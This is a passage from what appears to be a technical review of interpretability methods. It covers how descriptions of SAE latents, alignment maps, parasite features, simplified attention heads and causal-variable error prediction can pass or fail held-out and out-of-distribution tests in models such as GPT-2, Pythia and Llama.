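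*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with single neurons. On one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer strongly suggested song titles, or perhaps their grammatical structure. On other datasets, the top sentences showed different patterns. More sentences from the first dataset would probably have confirmed the original description, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Researchers describe latents in the same way as neurons and face the same risk with them.

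Current scoring methods test a description on passages it wasn't based on, using a language model as the judge. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) introduced two of these methods, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the judge reads the description and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the description. An older method, which takes more compute, has a model predict how strongly the latent activates and compares the predictions with the real values.

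The choice of test passages determines which errors these methods can find. Templeton and colleagues had a model rate, from 0 to 3, how well a description fitted passages on which the latent was active. This can reveal passages where the latent is active without the concept, but not passages where the concept is present and the latent is inactive. Using only the most strongly activating passages also leaves out weak activity, which is often harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues sample passages across the range of activation strengths and add random passages as controls.

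Random controls are often too easy. Suppose a latent activates on one passage in 10,000, always one about the programming language Dart, but its description is just "programming". If 1 per cent of all passages are about programming, 50 random controls will include an average of 0.5 programming passages. On a test with 50 activating passages and 50 controls, the description would score about 99.5 per cent, even though only one in 100 of the passages that fit it would activate the latent. Using passages about other programming languages as controls would expose the error.

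*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar real case. Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE latents, described a latent as responding to instructions for web development. New passages generated from that description didn't activate it, while passages generated from the narrower description "Dart programming language", with some typical terms, activated it strongly. Another latent had the description "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

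Generating passages from a description catches descriptions that are too broad, but not those that are too narrow. If a latent responds to every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge and its description is "the Golden Gate Bridge at sunset", all the generated passages will activate the latent. Sampling activating passages from the corpus would reveal the mistake, since most wouldn't mention a sunset.

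An average over latents can hide poor descriptions too. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents detect specific pairs of words, while a few constantly active latents do all the reconstruction. The average latent would have an excellent description, but the few that do the reconstruction would not. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each score by how often the latent is active.

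*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) holds out latents instead of passages. It trains a language model to describe a latent directly from its direction, then tests the model on new latents and on dictionaries absent from training. The model generalised to both, but the score measures agreement with filtered descriptions from Neuronpedia, not correctness, so a model that had learned to repeat the typical mistakes of those descriptions could still score well.

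### Good descriptions of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. When the researchers replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred, scores dropped to near chance.

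This last control suggests why descriptions of random networks do so well. As with probes on random networks, each word keeps its own vector, so the SAE can find latents for individual words. A description such as "the word 'river'" can then be accurate and hold on new passages even though the network has learned nothing.

To distinguish such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how each latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

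H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t in its top passages. H is zero if the latent responds to one token only. In the trained networks it rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it stayed low. A word-disjoint test would serve a similar purpose. The researcher would test a description on passages that express the same concept in words that the original passages didn't contain, as the French sentences did for the "living room" latent.

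Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, they let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs.

| Test | Baseline | Fully trained |
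|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Scores of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probes on a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing single attributes (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves more room to learn than it may seem. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept orthogonal to its starting point. With 73,728 latents to adjust, that may be enough to capture a good deal of real structure. The narrow margins are therefore better evidence that the standard tests are insensitive than that trained SAEs learn nothing.

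## Which wrong explanations still pass a held-out test?

Most of the wrong explanations described so far fail once the test data change enough. A lookup table of names fails on new names, and a latent that responds to an English phrase fails on its French translation. But an explanation that wrongly combines two real features of a network still passes, because each feature works on new data even though the network never combines them.

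In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a false rule of grammar. A competent language model predicts "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", because both subjects are singular. Its activations may still contain one direction that separates men from women and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. An alignment map can combine the two, so that swapping in the activation from a sentence about a woman makes the model write "are". The swap alone would then wrongly suggest that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature.

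### Measuring along one direction and writing along another

When a linear alignment map swaps a single coordinate, the new activation is

h\* = h_b + [ r · (h_s − h_b) ] w,

where h_b and h_s are again the base and source activations. The map measures the difference between them along r and adds that amount of w to the base. In an orthogonal matrix, r and w are the same direction. Other invertible linear maps can measure along one direction and write along another.

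Sutter and colleagues prove that a false alignment exists under three conditions:

- **Steering:** some direction s controls the output. Past a threshold on one side the network gives one answer, and past a threshold on the other side it gives the other.
- **Discrimination:** a different direction d separates two classes of input, with a gap between them.
- **Separation:** the gap is wide enough, compared with the spread within each class, for a swap between classes to cross the threshold while a swap within a class doesn't.

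If d and s are at right angles, the map in the proof has r = d and w = d + λs, where λ sets how far a difference along d moves the activation along s.

As a made-up example, suppose sentences about men lie between −1.1 and −0.9 along d, and sentences about women between 0.9 and 1.1. All of them lie between −3 and −2 along s, where values below −1 give a singular verb and values above 1 a plural one. With λ = 3, swapping a woman into a sentence about a man adds between 5.4 and 6.6 along s, which puts the activation between 2.4 and 4.6 and makes the verb plural. A swap between two men moves the activation by at most 0.6 along s, so the verb stays singular. The calculation uses only these ranges, so the results hold for any new sentence within them.

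A swap between two women also leaves the verb singular, although it should be plural under the false rule. The proof must therefore also assume that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm without any intervention. This assumption holds for the addition task below but not for the gender rule, for which the experiment measured only how far a swap shifts the odds.

An orthogonal matrix can't amplify a difference in this way, so the corresponding theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. For example, each class's distance from the midpoint along d must exceed the largest value along s plus the threshold. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because 0.9 is less than 3 + 1. Rotations are therefore safer, but they can still fit a wrong explanation when the conditions hold. The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps left open the possibility that linear maps are simple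 enough to trust, but this result makes that less likely.

### Gender, carrying and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole activation, applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates and swaps one of those two. They fitted the maps in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

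For the gender rule, the map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences in Pythia-1b and tested on 50 held-out pairs. It controlled the verb strongly, and more consistently than a rotation did. The experiment was repeated on two other models, and each map was scored by the logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the map scored 2.83 at its best layer, a factor of about 17, compared with 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation did as well as the more flexible map, and both raised the odds about twelvefold. For comparison, a map fitted to a genuine rule in Pythia-1b, that a plural subject takes a plural verb, scored 4.3, a factor of about 74.

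The second case involves a more plausible hypothesis than the gender rule, taken from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. To add 27 and 64, a network might store whether the last digits sum to more than 9, and use this variable to decide whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the variable. Sutter and colleagues trained their map on 34,400 pairs of sums, tested it on 1,000 held-out items, and found a strong alignment at layer 20.

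To examine the alignment, they plotted the two coordinates that the map had transformed. They moved the activation of a random test prompt to each point on a grid and recorded how much the answer changed. They made similar plots for the gender rule and for genuine number agreement. With the genuine rule, singular subjects lie where the model favours singular verbs, and plural subjects lie where it favours plural ones. With gender and carrying, both classes lie in a region where the output doesn't change. One diagonal separates the classes, and the output changes along the other. Moving a sum with a carry to where the sums without one lie therefore has no effect. The answer changes only when the activation leaves the area that the prompts normally occupy.

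They also removed the two coordinates from Llama's activations, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of coordinates gave an average of 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but tiny compared with what losing the carry should cause, since about 45 per cent of random two-digit sums involve a carry and a network that never carried would get those wrong. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for parts that a researcher removes. High accuracy after an ablation is therefore strong evidence that the network doesn't need those coordinates, but it doesn't prove that the network never uses them.

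As a third check, they trained maps at the same layer on a nonsense task, in which the carry changes the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 3, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the network uses the carry to add 10. This check resembles a control task for probes and has the same limitation. A network that did use a carry variable would also have a direction that separates sums with and without a carry, and a flexible map might connect that direction to "add 3" as well. The nonsense task shows that the method can succeed with false variables, but the plot and the ablation are more direct evidence about whether the carry variable is false.

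Another wrong explanation passed a stricter split, in which the training and test pairs shared no topic nouns or adjectives. Llama's task was to classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues used 600 training pairs, from which the map learned to use the topic to determine the label, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On the 400 test pairs, swapping in the other topic made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. The split didn't expose the error, because the model represents food and entertainment in a way that covers new words.

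### A dormant direction in GPT-2

The idea of two unrelated directions working together comes from an earlier dispute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which is always x. The first value is disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant because it could change the output but is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

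With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third value gives an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second values also gives 5, because the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. Variation in the disconnected first value has activated the dormant second one. The same happens for every pair of numbers, so no choice of test inputs can distinguish the genuine direction from the false one.

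Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They chose MLP layer 8, which contributes little to the task according to Wang and colleagues' circuit analysis. Its hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden directions have no effect on the output. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the order of the names in this layer and another in the residual stream just after it.

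The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the model has no preference on average, and a larger one means it prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part that affects later components | 13.5 | 127.5 |
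| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. (Every direction there can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues kept the part that the name-mover heads can read.) In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer.

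Overfitting doesn't explain these results. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a template that were all absent from training, a split as strict as any in the intervention studies described earlier. Makelov and colleagues did see overfitting when they trained on only two names, but their main experiment used half of a list of 216. When they replaced layer 8 with a random MLP and searched for a direction, they found one with an even stronger effect. They conclude that such directions exist because the layer sits between components that pass on the order of names, not because of anything the layer has learned.

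### What the reply disputes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing keeps the variation caused by inputs out of the directions that later components ignore, so a genuine representation can lie partly in those directions. To show this, they took the genuine direction for the third hidden value in the small network and applied the test of removing the disconnected part. The output in the example fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

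Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the calculation by Wu and colleagues depends on not restoring its length. If the length is restored, as an ordinary swap requires, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote to their reply that this rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it removes the drop. The false direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which still supports the broader warning against relying on it. The GPT-2 result is more informative because that layer has 768 outputs.

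The two groups also disagree about whether the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer passed a held-out test. It changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, which Wu and colleagues regard as finding nothing. They note that on a measure of preference strength, a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 per cent, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a job, so three with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer. Both points are reasonable, so this example is less worrying for interchange-intervention accuracy than for measures of preference strength. The parasite features don't have this weakness, because the maps for addition changed nearly all the answers.

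In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction in GPT-2 XL to each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to a single pair, with no separate test data, would probably fail on any other fact. This objection is easier to settle because an ordinary held-out test could show whether the direction fails.

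Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking more than a direction's effect on the output. They checked which components write to their residual-stream direction and found that only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values for the two orders of names, as the known circuit predicts. Sutter and colleagues' parasite features were all in the residual stream, so their results support the extra checks more than the advice on where to search.

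Parasite features also don't have to involve disconnected directions. The network may use the direction that separates the inputs for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary text. On this view, the explanation is false because the two directions are causally unrelated in the network. Sutter and colleagues don't fully define "causally unrelated", but they suggest two conditions, either of which should normally be sufficient. Either the concepts have nothing to do with each other, or moving along one direction doesn't affect what the other does. Gender and verb number meet the first condition, but a carry and a change of ten don't, because a carry should change the answer by ten. The case against the carry variable therefore depends on the experiments rather than on what the variable means.

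### Circuits that agree on every input

Some circuits also can't be told apart by their inputs and outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network and several possible interpretations of a single circuit. More than one algorithm passed interchange intervention tests, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of the network. A function of two bits has only four inputs, so a researcher who tests them all has no new input left for choosing between the candidates.

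Even unlimited test inputs may not expose a wrong explanation. For example, a network might copy a number x into two hidden units, a and b, and answer "positive" if 3a + b is greater than zero and "negative" otherwise. Circuit A keeps only a and circuit B keeps only b, each setting the other unit to zero. Both circuits agree with the network on every number, including numbers a million times larger than any in the training data.

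The researcher can tell the two circuits apart by giving unit a its value from another input, x′, and leaving unit b unchanged. Circuit A then predicts the sign of x′, and circuit B, which ignores unit a, predicts the sign of x. The network's answer is the sign of 3x′ + x. If x and x′ are drawn independently and uniformly from the range −1 to 1, circuit A is right 92 per cent of the time and circuit B 58 per cent. The circuits disagree only when x and x′ have opposite signs, and in five out of six of those cases the network's answer matches circuit A's prediction. Circuit A is the better explanation, but it is incomplete because unit b sometimes determines the answer.

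### New inputs and new interventions

An intervention test can check whether an explanation generalises to new inputs or to new interventions. Entity-disjoint and template-disjoint splits change the inputs but keep the intervention's map and coordinates the same. A researcher can also keep the inputs and change the intervention, for example by swapping a whole component, removing a subspace or moving the activation to a different point.

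| Explanation | New inputs it worked on | Could other inputs expose it? | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction that changes one fact, GPT-2 XL | None tested | Probably, with any other fact | Swap the whole MLP activation |
| Name order in an MLP layer, GPT-2 small | New names, objects, places and template | Unlikely | Swap the whole MLP activation |
| Gender controls the verb, Pythia-1b | New pairs of sentences | Only without a swap | Plot of the two coordinates |
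| Topic controls sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | New nouns and adjectives | Only without a swap | Ordinary sentences that cross topic and sentiment |
| Carry variable, Llama-3.1-8B | New sums | Unlikely | Removal of the two coordinates |
| Circuit B, invented network | Every number | No | Swap one hidden unit |

The gender and topic rules make false predictions about what the models do when nobody intervenes, so testing each algorithm on ordinary prompts is enough to reveal the error without a new split. The same test can't rule out the carry variable, because the proposed algorithm and the network both add correctly. A split by digits might make the map fail on some new sums, but this would show only that its direction for detecting a carry is imperfect, which could also happen with a genuine variable.

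Choosing interventions is difficult for the same reason as choosing inputs, because some are much further than others from anything the network normally encounters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far activations moved under three common kinds of intervention: patching along an average difference, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. Their baseline was the distance between two natural sets of activations. All three methods moved activations further than this baseline, even when the network's behaviour after the intervention was highly accurate. The researchers distinguish harmless shifts, along directions that later components ignore, from pernicious ones that activate unnatural pathways.

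Checking for unnatural activations won't catch every parasite feature, because a swap may produce an activation that other inputs produce in normal use. In the gender example, a sentence with a plural subject would do so. Banning unnatural states would also be too strict. In the invented network, a and b are equal on every input, so any intervention that separates the two circuits must create a combination that never occurs naturally.

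The size of the intervention can change which circuit looks better. Suppose the researcher leaves unit a alone and writes a value into unit b. With values between −1 and 1, circuit A is again right 92 per cent of the time and circuit B 58 per cent. With values between −10 and 10, circuit B is right 92.5 per cent of the time and circuit A 57.5 per cent.

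## Must an explanation predict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs?

An explanation that fails on unfamiliar inputs may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right about the familiar inputs while the network does something different on the new ones. The second case occurred in some of the small networks that Li and colleagues trained to classify strings of brackets. On the training strings, counting the brackets and checking their nesting give the same answer. All 270 networks classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. On unfamiliar strings, which had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, 18 of the single-layer networks accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, instead of counting brackets or checking nesting.

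On familiar strings, this shortcut would classify every positive example correctly but only half of the negative ones, or 75 per cent overall, so the networks can't have relied on it there. If a researcher had correctly found that the networks count the brackets in familiar strings, that explanation would have predicted that they accept every unfamiliar string, but they rejected about 55 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of strings they trained on.

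### Four possible outcomes

A test on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to track what the network does as well as whether the explanation predicts it.

| | Explanation predicts the outputs | Explanation doesn't predict them |
|---|---|---|
| Network behaves as it did on familiar inputs | The explanation holds beyond its fitting data | The explanation is wrong or too narrow |
| Network behaves differently | The explanation covers the change as well | The explanation was wrong, or it was right and the network switched to another method |

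If the network behaves as before on unfamiliar inputs but the explanation no longer predicts what it does, the explanation is at fault. One example is the rule "drop the name that occurs twice" for the indirect object task. When both names occur twice, the rule drops both, but GPT-2 small still prefers the right one.

A correct prediction supports an explanation less when the network behaves as before than when its behaviour changes, because many rival explanations would also predict no change. If a network answers 96 per cent of new inputs correctly, an explanation that always predicts the right answer will agree with it 96 per cent of the time and miss every error. Few explanations would correctly predict when the network starts to fail.

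The bottom right outcome is ambiguous, and testing more unfamiliar inputs of the same kind won't resolve it. A researcher can instead run a stronger test on the familiar inputs, such as swapping a whole component or removing the coordinates that supposedly matter. If the explanation fails that test, it was already wrong on the familiar inputs. If it passes, the researcher can fit a new explanation to the unfamiliar inputs and check whether it involves different parts of the network.

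### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by plotting only the few directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) put the simplified activations back into small transformers and checked whether the models still gave the same answers.

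They simplified attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and it gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query better. They tried three simplifications:

- **Fewer directions:** keep only the few directions that best capture the keys and queries.
- **Clusters:** replace each key and query with the nearest of a limited set of typical vectors.
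- **One-hot attention:** give all the attention to the token with the best match.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences. The third needs no data.

The networks had two layers with one attention head each, and learned to predict brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. The networks got all of these right in new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, almost all in strings with new patterns, and about 75 per cent in strings nested more deeply than in training.

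When the simplified network kept only four directions in the second layer's keys and queries, it agreed with the original on nearly 100 per cent of predictions for familiar patterns. On new patterns the two often disagreed, although the original was still almost always right. A researcher who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Even with eight directions, the simplified network failed at depths 11 and 12 in some cases where the original succeeded.

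One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It matched the original model on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so it failed to predict some of the original's errors. Friedman and colleagues found that on deep strings the original sometimes gives the most attention to the correct bracket but still answers wrongly, apparently because it also gives more attention to other tokens. One-hot attention leaves out those tokens, which made little difference on shallower strings. Overfitting can't explain the mismatch, because this simplification doesn't use any data.

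Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that they trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original. They counted only characters that the original predicted correctly, so the test couldn't show whether the simplified versions predict the original's errors. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that need precise use of earlier text, such as repeating a name in a function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in another language. But agreement didn't noticeably fall on Java functions with deeper nesting, the change that had been hardest for the bracket networks. They suggest that in real code, other features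 of the context also indicate which bracket comes next.

### Predicting errors from causal variables

An explanation that has found a variable the network really uses should help predict when the network will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They ran distributed alignment search on familiar inputs that the model answers correctly to locate a variable, then predicted whether the model would answer other inputs correctly.

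Their first method, counterfactual simulation, takes a new input x and copies the variable's value from x into k familiar inputs, b₁ to b_k. The score is

score(x) = (1/k) × (number of b's for which the output matches the algorithm's prediction).

For example, suppose the model has to name the country a city is in. If it answers "Peru" for a new city, inserting the country variable from that run into prompts about other cities should make it answer "Peru" there too. If this works only occasionally, the model probably didn't reach its answer in the usual way, so the method predicts an error without using the correct answer.

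The second method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to tell the variable's values apart on familiar inputs, then uses the classifier's confidence on the new input as the score. An unfamiliar input may fall between the known values or far from all of them, and low confidence then predicts an error.

They compared these methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its output, and with an ordinary probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The model got half of the inputs in each test set wrong, so a method couldn't score well by always predicting success. The table gives the AUC for ten changes to the inputs. Each row shows the best of four versions of the confidence measure, which favours that baseline.

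| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a bracket? Lira signs for dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| The same, with typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Indirect object: new template | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
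| Country of a city: template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city: examples only from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Exam questions: a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Pretending not to know Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
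| Pretending not to know Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. On familiar inputs, its average AUC was only slightly higher than the ordinary probe's, at 0.904 against 0.883. On the changed inputs, the averages were 0.862 and 0.714, so a random split would have hidden most of the difference. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the located variables, it averaged 0.781 on the changed inputs, so part of the advantage comes from locating those variables and the rest from intervening.

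Simulation's advantage over confidence also depends on how much the change disrupts the model. In the city task, the familiar prompts began with one worked example. When Huang and colleagues used two examples, both with Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 per cent, and confidence and simulation predicted errors about equally well (AUCs of 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The best AUC for confidence was 0.739, but for simulation it was still 0.931.

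Simulation did less well on exam questions. Even on familiar ones, its AUC was 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. The variable for these questions is only the position of the chosen answer in the list, and Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this incomplete explanation. Questions on law and algebra share a multiple-choice format but probably not much of the reasoning.

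They also found that some variables in early layers had high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest using error prediction to choose between alignments with similar IIA.

These results are good evidence that causal variables can help predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but the method predicts only that the model will fail, not which wrong answer it will give. Huang and colleagues also didn't try simulation with a false variable that passes intervention tests, like the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. If such a variable predicted errors equally well, success at this task wouldn't show that an explanation is correct.

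### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Li and colleagues made predictions about unfamiliar inputs without requiring the explanation to describe a cause. They looked for attention heads that track violations, which are positions where a string has so far had more closing brackets than opening ones, something that never happens in a properly nested string. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from all other positions in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both.

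Researchers predicted that a network with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the rule. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

On a random split, a network's training settings predicted its rule even better than hierarchical heads did. Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 of the networks and tested them on the other 120. The number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) predicted the rule with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for hierarchical heads. But when they held out all the networks that shared a depth and weight decay, the AUC for training settings fell to 0.54, almost chance, while hierarchical heads still reached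 0.73. The random split had the same weakness as it does for names, because every combination of settings recurred in the test set and a predictor could learn which rule usually went with each one.

Next, they removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This weakened the nesting rule in networks whose heads focused on violations in unfamiliar strings, as expected if these heads supported it. But it strengthened the rule in networks with a second type of head, which attended to the other positions in these strings. Heads of the second type were just as closely associated with the nesting rule, even though they worked against it.

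The reversal appears when Li and colleagues sort the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. The prediction uses only behaviour on familiar strings, and when they sort the heads by that instead, removing the patterns tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. The results differ because some heads change what they attend to on the new strings. The experiment shows that a pattern can predict a rule while weakening it, but this is less clear for patterns that one could observe in advance.

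A second experiment used 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so moving either to the front gives the same question. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does", so the two rules give different questions. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found them in 59 networks. About 76 per cent of these followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, modestly more than the 67 per cent or so of all 79 that the reported figures imply. Removing these heads' attention patterns changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the pattern helped to predict the rule although the networks didn't depend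 on it.

Li and colleagues present their result as proof that a pattern can predict a model's behaviour without causing it, not that this holds in general. They defend prediction as a goal in itself by comparing it to genetics, where researchers can use one inherited trait to predict another without knowing the mechanism. Their approach is harder to apply to a large commercial model, because nobody can train hundreds of copies to find out which patterns go with which behaviour.

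### If every network implements every algorithm

Philosophers have long debated when a physical system counts as running a particular program. On an early view, a system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that each step in one matches a step in the other. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, and their objections are known as triviality arguments. David Chalmers replied by dividing the program's state into components and requiring the causal relations among parts of the system to match those among the components.

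In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard interpret the main theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument. An unrestricted alignment map also satisfies causal requirements, so under mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it, they see no basis for allowing only "natural" maps or for requiring an independent theory of what a network's states represent. The theorem's map gives perfect control, since it lets one set each variable of the algorithm without changing the others. They therefore accept this minimal notion of implementation, but ask for more from an explanation.

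They illustrate the difference with a small circuit for the hierarchical equality task, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The textbook algorithm stores whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Their circuit stores whether the left pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never stores whether the right pair matches, but one can recover this from the left-pair value and the final answer, which are equal exactly when the right pair matches. The circuit therefore implements the textbook algorithm in the minimal sense. However, changing only the left-pair variable requires replacing the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, as well as overwriting a value.

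Many people would deny that this circuit really runs the textbook algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute that reaction to the expectation that an explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and a psychologist concludes that the child uses the textbook algorithm. The child should then also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If they can't compare the arrows, the state that seemed to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

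They think the minimal notion is enough only when a researcher wants to explain one precisely defined mapping from inputs to outputs, in one system at one time. They think this almost never happens, because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and often want to know what it will do after further training, and because most tasks are open-ended.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the experiments on causal variables, which support this view. (Icard co-wrote both papers.) They also expect an algorithm to have little chance of predicting new behaviour if the map to it is foreign to how the network works. The evidence for this is mixed. They report that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps even with reversible neural networks, but that was true only of the algorithm that copies one input. For the algorithm with two equalities, a learned map mostly worked on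 new vectors, even in an untrained network. The false link between topic and sentiment in Llama also carried over to new nouns and adjectives. Success on new instances therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm reflects how the network works. The new vectors came from the same range as the old ones, though, so they were a weaker test than a change from faces to arrows would be.

### Declaring the range of inputs

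*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets the researcher choose the range of queries, because no choice is correct for every purpose. A researcher who wants to predict behaviour in new settings has to include queries about those settings, but this isn't necessary for describing existing behaviour. Once the researcher has declared the range of queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is a factual matter.

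The results on simplified models support requiring an explanation to state which kinds of unfamiliar input it covers. One-hot attention matched the network on new bracket patterns but not on deeper nesting, so "it generalises out of distribution" would be true only of the first test.

A narrower range makes an explanation easier to defend but can't make it the only one that fits. Let Z(Q) be the set of admissible explanations that answer every query in Q correctly. If Q′ is part of Q, then

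Z(Q) ⊆ Z(Q′),

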